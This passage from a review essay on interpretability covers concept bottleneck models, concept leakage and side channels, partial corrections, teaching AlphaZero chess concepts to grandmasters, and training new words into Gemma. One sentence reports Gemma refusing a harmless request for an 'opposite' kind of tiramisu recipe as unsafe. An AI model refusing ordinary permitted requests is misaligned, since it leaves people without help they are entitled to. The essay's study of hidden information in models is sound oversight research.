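| All uncertain concepts, always right | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| All uncertain concepts, by someone right 80% of the time | 86.0% | 80.5% |

With the complete list, the bottleneck model starts below the unconstrained network because it detects some concepts badly. Its estimates of whether a robot has knees are no better than guesses. When every concept estimate is corrected, its accuracy rises to four points above the unconstrained network's. With the incomplete list, it stays about two points below even after every correction, because no one can correct a concept that isn't on the list. Errors are more common where the list falls short. After all corrections, the model is right about 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the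 rest.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that pass on some information from the picture besides the listed concepts. With the incomplete list, none beat the unconstrained network, even after perfect corrections. One design retained the missing information, because a separate program trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the foot shape from the model's internal activity 99% of the time. But the model had learned from familiar feet and made little use of the information in the form it took for unfamiliar ones.

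The right concepts can also make a model perform much better than an unconstrained one. In another test, models checked completed Sudoku grids and could decline to answer, but had to be correct on 99% of the grids they judged. The unconstrained network could judge only 2.6% of the grids, while a standard bottleneck model judged 80%. The bottleneck model's 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was valid. With only 1,000 training grids, labels for these concepts gave it a large advantage, because they divided the problem into parts that the unconstrained network had to find by itself.

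### Where the gap nearly vanishes

Skirzyński and colleagues caution that their artificial tasks may overestimate performance on real data. Photographs of places and objects give a more realistic comparison. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used concepts that the language model GPT-3 had generated from the category names. Their bottleneck model correctly classified photographs of 365 kinds of place 35.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for an unconstrained model built on the same image network.

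On 100 kinds of object, the accuracy gap depended on the image network and on the model that scored the concepts. The table compares three image networks. In each case, a second model, either SAIL or SigLIP, supplied the concept scores for training by measuring how well a photograph matches a phrase.

| Image network | Unconstrained | Bottleneck with SAIL | Bottleneck with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
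| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

With the strongest combination, the gap is only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement comes from replacing SAIL with SigLIP, which adds no concepts to the list. SigLIP may score the listed concepts better, but because the scores are precise numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, they can also carry information that has little to do with those concepts.

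Tapli and colleagues show that a bottleneck model's accuracy can depend little on which phrases it uses as concepts. Many recent bottleneck models only multiply and add in both steps, so the two steps can amount to a single step from photograph to answer. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, it still identified over 85% of the objects. To address this, they made the first step more complex. Nonsense concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

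The gap also nearly vanishes when people do not choose the concepts in advance. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an unconstrained model, called the teacher. A program called a sparse autoencoder breaks the underlying network's activity into a large pool of recurring patterns. The method then adds patterns to a list one at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for what the bottleneck still gets wrong compared with the teacher. It stops when the bottleneck is close enough to the teacher or when further patterns no longer help. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the resulting models stay close to the teacher's accuracy.

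This works because the list consists of distinctions the network already makes. People or programs name the chosen patterns only at the end. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen patterns but not for thousands. Their method keeps the model small enough to inspect, but it does not confine the model to human concepts. If a pattern has no good name, someone will probably give it an approximate one, as OpenAI's researchers did with the sentiment neuron.

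Developers of language models face the same trade-off, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). The models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* combine contributions from known concepts and a much larger set of unknown ones. Such a model can keep information that the known concepts leave out, but people can recognise only part of what goes into its answers.

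A bottleneck can also consist of ordinary text. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), a language model summarises a student's answers to a set of questions, and another model predicts from the summary alone how the student will do on new ones. In one example with 30 past questions and four new ones, two predictions were wrong with a 128-token summary, but all four were right with a summary of either 256 or 512 tokens. One student is very little evidence, but the example fits Hewitt and colleagues' argument that ordinary language can express almost anything given enough words.

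### Concept frustration

Parisini and colleagues argue that a missing concept can disturb the concepts on the list, whereas in the studies so far it is only absent. They imagine a "flatworlder" who navigates the Earth by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, these distances always add up to about 20,000 kilometres, so moving towards one pole means moving away from the other.

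If the traveller starts at the equator, 10,000 kilometres from each pole, and descends halfway to the centre of the Earth, both distances shrink to 5,000 kilometres, measured along a sphere at that depth. The flatworlder's two concepts no longer behave as opposites, and the flatworlder can't explain why without the concept of depth.

Parisini and colleagues call such a concept frustrating. Their definition needs two known concepts, 1 and 2, and an unknown one, u. Let *s* be the similarity between two concepts, positive if they tend to go together and negative if they oppose each other. The three are frustrated if:

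sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁ᵤ × s₂ᵤ)

For the flatworlder, the two distances oppose each other, so s₁₂ is negative. Depth opposes both, so the product on the right is positive. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where interactions may push each of three neighbouring atoms to point the opposite way from the other two, but at least one pair must point the same way.

Parisini and colleagues overstate frustration when they describe it as a contradiction between concepts. Three quantities can each have a correlation of −0.4 with the other two without any inconsistency. Frustration violates only the expectation that, when two concepts are opposites, a third concept opposed to one will go along with the other.

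Parisini and colleagues look for frustration in a real network by treating each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder to find candidates for the unknown concept. Comparing the ordinary angles between directions did not reliably reveal frustration, so they weight each direction by how strongly it affects an unconstrained model's answer in borderline cases.

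They tested this measure of frustration on a treasure hunt, in which a model has to decide whether a treasure lies within a certain distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, frustration averaged 0.20 on a round Earth and 0.13 on a flat one. But the bottleneck model was about 7 points less accurate than the unconstrained one in both worlds, so the additional frustration on the round Earth hardly affected accuracy in this task.

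### A formula for the loss

Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the known concepts alone. They assume that concepts follow bell curves, and that the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus some random noise, is above zero. The accuracy is then:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + noise)]

T₁ is the signal in the known concepts. T₂ measures whether the unknown concepts reinforce or counteract that signal. T₃ is the part of the unknown concepts' signal that can be inferred from the known concepts, and T₄ is the part that cannot.

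The table shows the effect of changing the covariance between one known concept and one unknown concept. Each concept has a weight of 1, and there is no noise. The known concept has a variance of 1, and so does the part of the unknown concept that the known one cannot predict.

| | Independent | Covariance +0.5 | Covariance −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2T₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| T₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
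| T₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy from the known concept alone | 75% | 81% | 65% |

With a covariance of +0.5, for example, the square root is √2.25 = 1.5, and the accuracy is 1/2 + 0.983/π, or about 81%. Someone who knew both concepts would be 100% accurate in all three cases.

A high value of the known concept always favours "yes". If the covariance is negative, a high value also makes a low value of the unknown concept more likely, which favours "no", so the known concept becomes a less reliable guide. The harm depends on the concepts' weights as well as the sign of the covariance. If the unknown concept had a weight of −1, a covariance of +0.5 would lower the accuracy to 65%. The example is not a case of frustration as defined above, which needs two known concepts. It shows that the accuracy lost to a missing concept depends on how that concept relates to the ones people kept, as well as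 on its own importance.

### Simulated and real tests

Parisini and colleagues trained models on 600 simulated datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. In a third of the datasets, the unknown concepts were independent of the known ones. In another third, they correlated with the known ones in a way that fitted the existing relations, and in the final third they caused frustration.

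| Unknown concepts | Bottleneck model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Correlated but consistent | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Frustrating | 69.9% | 93.6% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 15 to 24 points. In comparisons of matched datasets, frustration accounts for only about 1.6 of those points. That effect is statistically reliable, but the formula does not clearly explain it, because frustration should act mainly through T₂, which did not differ reliably between the consistent and the frustrating datasets (p = 0.74). The formula assumes that the model has the true values of the known concepts, but the trained models had to estimate them. Their estimates were much worse when the unknown concepts were correlated with the known ones, and worst under frustration, so part of the loss probably comes from errors in estimating the known concepts.

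In two further tests on real data, Parisini and colleagues trained one model with three concepts and another with one of the three missing. The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment, which goes along with both. The second task used 887 photographs of gulls and terns. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern.

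Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the other two in both tests, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used ten pairs of models and gave p = 0.0488, the largest value below the usual threshold of 0.05 that the statistical test can give with ten pairs. The pairs were also not fully independent, because their training data overlapped heavily. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for the headlines and from 64% to 76% for the birds, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

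There was also no comparison with a third concept that does not cause frustration, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from resolving the frustration or just from giving the model more labels.

### Do the old concepts change?

Parisini and colleagues conclude that adding a missing concept reorganises the old ones. When they added the concept of intensity, the model's directions for positive and negative sentiment shifted and conflicted less with the patterns the autoencoder had found. They compare this to conceptual change in science, citing Kuhn, and to Einstein's reorganisation of space, time and motion.

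The experiment somewhat resembles Kuhn's clusters of terms in that the old concepts changed because of their relation to a new one.

But the program that scored the headlines for positive sentiment gave each headline the same score before and after the third concept was added, so only the model's way of estimating the score changed. By contrast, Copernicus's change to the concept of a planet reclassified the Earth as one. The shift may also have a simpler explanation. Parisini and colleagues trained the concepts and the answer together, so training would have encouraged a model without an entry for intensity to encode some information about it in the other two entries. Adding a separate entry would have reduced that pressure.

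The experimenters also knew in advance which concept was missing. They chose intensity because they could already measure it and had checked that it would cause frustration. A scientist in the flatworlder's position would see only that the known concepts behave oddly, and would still have to work out that the missing one was depth. The measure might help by pointing to a pattern in the network's activity worth investigating.

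People already have the concepts of foot shape and sentiment intensity, so these tests are little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost without concepts that people have never thought of. An accuracy gap that remained after people had added every concept they could think of would be more suggestive of such a loss, but it could still be due to poor detection of the listed concepts.

A more direct test could start with the patterns that Stammer and colleagues' method selects. Researchers would try to teach people each pattern, then remove from the model the patterns that people still couldn't recognise in new examples. If the model became much less accurate, that would be evidence that the removed patterns contained useful knowledge those people had been unable to learn.

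## Experiments: hidden information in labelled concepts

A model that loses little accuracy to its bottleneck may have a good list of concepts, or it may be passing the missing information through the concepts it has. Suppose a model has to tell gulls from terns in photographs of black-winged birds, and "black wings" is the only concept on its list. The true value is "yes" for every bird, so the concept can't separate the two. But the model enters a probability. If it enters 0.83 for gulls and 0.97 for terns, every entry rounds to a correct "yes", and the next step can still use the difference to identify every bird.

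Training rewards this because it can reduce the species error by more than it raises the concept error. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. If the model enters 0.83 instead of 0.97 for a gull, the concept error rises from 0.03 to 0.19, but the species error can fall from 0.69, the error of a coin toss, to almost nothing. Giving the concept error more weight does not necessarily prevent this, because the model can use numbers that are closer together, such as 0.96 and 0.97.

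### Measuring leakage

Task leakage occurs when the number a model assigns to a concept carries more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when that number carries more information about another concept than the true value does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for each and illustrates them with a task in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. The table adapts this task to birds, with invented numbers in the last column. All four kinds of bird are equally common.

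| Black wings | Hooked bill | Right answer | Number entered for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Rounded to yes or no, the entry for "black wings" is always right. Someone who knows nothing about a bird has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Learning the true wing colour removes 0.31 bits, but learning the number removes all 0.81, because only 0.1 goes with "no". The task leakage score is the difference as a share of the total:

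task leakage = (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62

The true wing colour carries no information about the bill, but the number carries half a bit, because it reveals whether the bill is hooked for every bird without black wings. The inter-concept score, which adjusts for how much the two entries vary, is 0.41 if the entry for "hooked bill" is a correct yes or no.

The list in this example is complete because the two concepts determine the answer, yet the model still leaks. Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage not only to incomplete lists but also to concept representations with too much capacity, a final step too simple for the task, and too little weight on the concept error. When they gave the concept error a weight of only 0.01 in their two-concept task, the numbers for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept.

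A low score does not guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs in their robot experiments, and one design scored almost zero on each. That design predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not improve its predictions.

### When the labels stop explaining the answer

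Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple solid shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have changed nothing. One model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts from the start, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because its final step relied on details in the predicted values that the true values lack.

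They describe how this could endanger a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If training has hidden signs of spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score will unknowingly erase them. The recommendation may then change because the model has lost the information about spread.

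*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the hidden information to the way developers train these models. Training requires each concept's number to contain everything about the concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A single number could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

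Their remedy is a penalty on whatever part of the number the true concept cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the entry towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the model pays for using any value in between to carry something else. (These entries are raw scores, which a further step turns into probabilities.)

The effect was large on pictures of a robotic arm holding an object, where models had to name the object's shape. The list of concepts left out the arm's position, and the concepts it included were weak predictors of shape. A standard bottleneck model still named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. With the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, close to the 24.2% reached by two designs that passed on only yes-or-no values. All the models detected the listed concepts perfectly, so about 75 percentage points of the standard model's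 accuracy came from information outside the labelled concepts.

On photographs of birds, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy and much less leakage from a related penalty, on birds and two other collections. Removing irrelevant detail can help a model generalise, so tightening a bottleneck does not always lower accuracy. It must do so when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs and the model would otherwise have used.

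### The case for a side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but thinks that trying to eliminate it is a mistake, because most real concept lists are incomplete. A developer can instead add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that goes to the final step alongside the concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* partly agrees, arguing that task leakage can be useful if developers control it well but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

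In the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 standard bird concepts. The baseline model, which has minimal leakage, used only these. Its final step learned from the true concept labels, separately from the part that detects the concepts. The other model also had a side channel of 500 numbers.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and a side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
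| Concept detection | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The second row gives the chance that a model assigns a higher number for a concept to a bird that has it than to one that doesn't. The side channel added almost 26 points of accuracy and barely affected how well the model recognised concepts. People could also still correct the model's concepts. After several corrections, the model with the side channel was more accurate than the model without it was after all 22 concepts were corrected.

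Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the species, X the photograph and C the true concepts, and divide each concept's representation into a part that corrections change and a residual part, R, that they leave alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residual contains everything relevant that the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second condition, localization, is that a concept affects the answer only through the part that corrections change. If the side channel also encoded "black wings", for example, correcting the labelled entry might have no effect.

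To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the training error:

total error = species error + λ × concept error + μ × species error with every concept corrected

For the third term, the training program overwrites the concepts with their true values and makes the model predict the species again. This trains the final step to use true concepts and the side channel to supply what they lack. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected entries is simpler than storing the same information twice.

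One experiment gives this idea some support. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, chose 22 of its internal units, and trained it with the third term but without concept error. People could then correct the network through those units, which had come to track the 22 concepts with a detection score of about 81%. Without the third term, several leaky designs hardly benefited from corrections when the concept list was incomplete.

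### What a successful correction proves

Consider a model that calls a bird a tern if the following score is above zero, and a gull otherwise:

score = 3 × forked tail + side channel

Suppose the model has missed a forked tail and the side channel contributes −4. Correcting the tail from 0 to 1 raises the score from −4 to −1, which is the right direction, but the answer is still "gull", and the displayed concept doesn't explain why. If the side channel contributed −2, the same correction would change the answer to "tern", and a birdwatcher might conclude that the tail had determined the answer.

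A successful correction therefore shows that the model uses the concept, but not that it uses nothing else. Parisini and colleagues similarly conclude that, in standard bottleneck models, a fall in accuracy as people correct concepts indicates leakage, but a rise does not rule it out. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that a model that bypasses its concepts should gain little when they are set to true values and lose little when they are set to false ones. The paper calls sensitivity to these changes responsiveness, but does not treat it as a direct measure of leakage.

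Espinosa Zarlenga offers further evidence that the side-channel model reasons acceptably. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same as in the model without a side channel. Two models without side channels, trained from different random starting points, shared an average of 4.45. This shows that the concepts matter in much the same way in both models, but the side channel could still have more influence than the concepts, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five concepts each add 1 to a score and 500 side-channel numbers each subtract 0.02, the concepts add 5 in total and the side channel subtracts 10.

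The side-channel model is 26 points more accurate than the other model, so it must be right where the other is wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. In most of those cases, the 22 concepts are probably not the whole reason for the side-channel model's answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage could offer nothing better. The first point is right, but the second conflates explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's answer. Although the tight model's concepts cannot fully explain why the bird is a tern, they fully explain why the model called it one, including when the model was wrong. An overseer needs that explanation to find the model's mistakes.

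### Corrections one at a time

The third training term covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but a busy person will correct only two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage do not make these partial corrections safe. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, however large.

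This happens because the final step learns from combinations of concepts and side-channel values, but a correction changes only the concepts. Suppose a model tends to miss black wings in strong sunlight, and its side channel registers the glare. In training, "no black wings" often appears together with glare, and the final step learns what that combination usually indicates. If a person corrects the entry to "black wings", the result is a combination that was rare or absent in training, so the final step's output is unpredictable.

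The proof concerns constructed cases, so Verghese and colleagues also measured how often corrections do harm in practice. They made 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained side-channel models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the model's average error was at any point higher than before any corrections.

| Training | Species accuracy | Harmful orders | Worst increase in error, on average |
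|---|---|---|---|
| With the term for full correction | 78.21% | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| With a further term for each single correction | 78.11% | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

The further term penalises any increase in error when someone corrects one more concept. It nearly removes the harm with almost no loss of accuracy. The increases were small even without it. Models trained with neither term ended up with an error 0.0198 higher once every concept was correct, almost four times the worst partial increase in the first row. The random orders of correction may also differ from the ones people would choose. Even so, accuracy after full correction is a poor guide to the errors a person will see while still correcting concepts. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what the task needed, which is when developers have most reason to add a side channel.

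### Right label, wrong evidence

A model can also mislead people without a side channel if it predicts a concept from something other than the feature the label names. Saralajew and colleagues investigated why bird classifiers are more accurate than the true concepts seem to allow. They trained networks to predict concepts from image patches of limited size, then tested how well a simple program could identify the species from the concept scores alone.

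| Width of the patch behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy comes with the first restriction, when concept accuracy falls by only about five points. This is probably because a network that sees the whole bird recognises the species and fills in its typical features. Training encourages this because every photograph of a species has the same labels. Changing the network may have altered more than the patch size, so the table does not give an exact breakdown of the drop.

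Using small patches did not ensure that the network scored each concept from the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues traced each score to the patch that produced it. The patch lay near the head for 80% of the head concepts tested, but near the body for only 18% of the body concepts. The network often scored bodies, wings and tails from the head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels made separately for each photograph raised the body figure to 46%.

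The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers but displays only a single probability for it. In one such model, blurring lowered the displayed probability by only 0.034 on average but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user would have seen the answer change while the stated reasons stayed almost the same.

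This also affects corrections. If the entry for "striped wing" really reflects the shape of the head, a person who changes the entry after examining the wing gives the final step false evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, so how often this causes errors is unknown. They agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage may be harmless, but argue that developers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

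Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common defence against leakage, would not solve this problem. In a standard bottleneck model trained on the species-wide labels, the rounded scores were enough to identify a bird's species with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the unrounded scores.

### What the displayed concepts are worth to people

A tight bottleneck is worth the accuracy it loses only if people make good use of the concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people, who either sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones or told two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts and had separately trained parts, which left little opportunity for leakage. The models were right on 80% of the items that people saw.

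| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

The overall gain from showing people the concepts as well as the answer was small and not statistically significant. Concepts helped most with emails that the model had misclassified. People who saw only the answer judged 55% of these correctly, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts. An overseer needs this kind of help, but it did not extend to the group who could change the concepts. The sparrow study found no significant effect of this kind.

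About a third of the people who could change a concept never did. Those who did were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw the answer alone, though they may have been more attentive to begin with. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes an expert study in which only about half of the changes corrected errors. The experts made the rest to see how the model would respond. If a model had a side channel, such experiments would teach people how it responds to its listed concepts, but nothing about the information in the side channel.

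The right choice therefore depends on how people will use the output. A birdwatcher identifying a bird in a photograph should prefer the model that is right 73% of the time. A doctor who has to justify a treatment, or an inspector checking whether a decision was made for a forbidden reason, may do better with a less accurate model whose concepts fully account for its answers. The worst choice is a model whose displayed concepts seem to explain its answers fully but carry hidden information that also affects them.

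If a side channel is openly declared, people at least know that the explanation is partial. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also limits the side channel during training, so that the model relies on its concepts where it can, and proposes a measure of how far its predictions depend on those concepts. A user could then learn that half of an answer came from unlabelled numbers, but not what those numbers represent. To recover the accuracy without that gap in the explanation, someone would have to work out what the side channel carries and add it to the list of concepts, which is possible only if people can learn to recognise it.

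## Experiments: teaching machine concepts to people

A bottleneck would restrict an AI less if its vocabulary could grow. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, proposed that an AI compute in any way that works but interact with people through symbols they already understand. The system would also detect when it needs more symbols, and could usually ask its users for the missing concept. If it outperforms people, they may not have the concept either, and the system would have to teach it, as tutoring software does. Teaching could fail if people are unable to learn the concept, rather than merely lacking a word for it.

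### Finding concepts in a chess program

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn machine concepts, because players have recorded their knowledge for centuries and ratings measure skill well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be decoded from its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

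AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which would typically earn it about 61% of the points in a match, so these positions probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

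In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a rejected line. They looked for a list of weights, v, for which:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step

The dot means multiplying each number in the activity by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if AlphaZero's plan gradually gains space, v might give weight to the parts of the network that track space. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can satisfy the inequality, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

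A vector found in this way may represent a familiar idea or a quirk of one position, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

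The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set, and tried to reconstruct v from them:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in the games people play, so a grandmaster might understand a novel idea but have no occasion to use it.

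### Testing four champions

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

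| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The published gain for the fourth player, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24, a gain of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Given those results and the total gain, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain might still be significant, but much less clearly. If we count only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The first player, who started at zero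 and so could not get worse, also supplied five of the eleven extra correct answers.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players, so the gain may have little to do with the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions could have settled the matter. The researchers ran this comparison with the student networks, and training on a concept also improved play in random positions, so some of the benefit was general even for a machine. They describe the human results as only a proof of concept, which seems right.

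The filters also limit what we can conclude about human capacity. The players saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure what they couldn't learn either, since many of the discarded vectors probably represented known ideas or nothing general. And a student network with the same design and training history as its teacher may easily learn some things that a person would find hard.

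### Knowledge without a name

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance.

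One concept combines two ideas that chess players already know, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, in a way that surprised them. The grandmaster who studied it went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description could apply to much of chess, and they acknowledge that their explanations may miss some of the concept's depth.

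If the players did learn the concepts, their existing vocabulary did not limit them, because they learned from examples without any words. This is again Kuhn's distinction between learning and translating. But such a concept would still not fit through a text bottleneck, because a player could use it at the board and be unable to describe it in a report that someone else could check.

Hewitt and colleagues propose to solve this problem by coining words for machine concepts. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" because they have spent years discussing games together, and their discussions would be very long without them. A useful new word has to be general enough for people to reuse and specific enough to be informative. The concept must also be just beyond what the learner can already manage, which Hewitt and colleagues call proximity. This requirement is a good reason to teach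 champions first.

Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections, including that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They respond that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. But superhuman ability doesn't always widen that gap. Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can also be superhuman through sheer computing power. A pocket calculator, for example, needs no concepts that we lack.

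Others would rather have a complete map of a network's circuits, or an exact account of its mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. They also ask where an exact account should stop, since below the circuits are the code, the silicon and the atoms. These are good reasons to want some abstraction, but they do not show that new words are the best kind, because a new word marks a concept as unfamiliar without explaining it.

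### A model explains a new word

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can add a word by adding a list and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a small model from Google. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scores when it was asked to make them "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of the opposite kind, Gemma refused to provide unsafe recipes. The new word helped people see that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

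Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model could explain such a word. They trained seven words, each on 2,100 examples that paired a request for "a [new word] answer" with a particular kind of response, such as flattery or a single sentence. Training never included a description of the word. When they asked Gemma about the word for wrong answers, it described such answers as incomplete or meaningless and "like a digital shrug".

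A model can make up an explanation, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the request in place of the word. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
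|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
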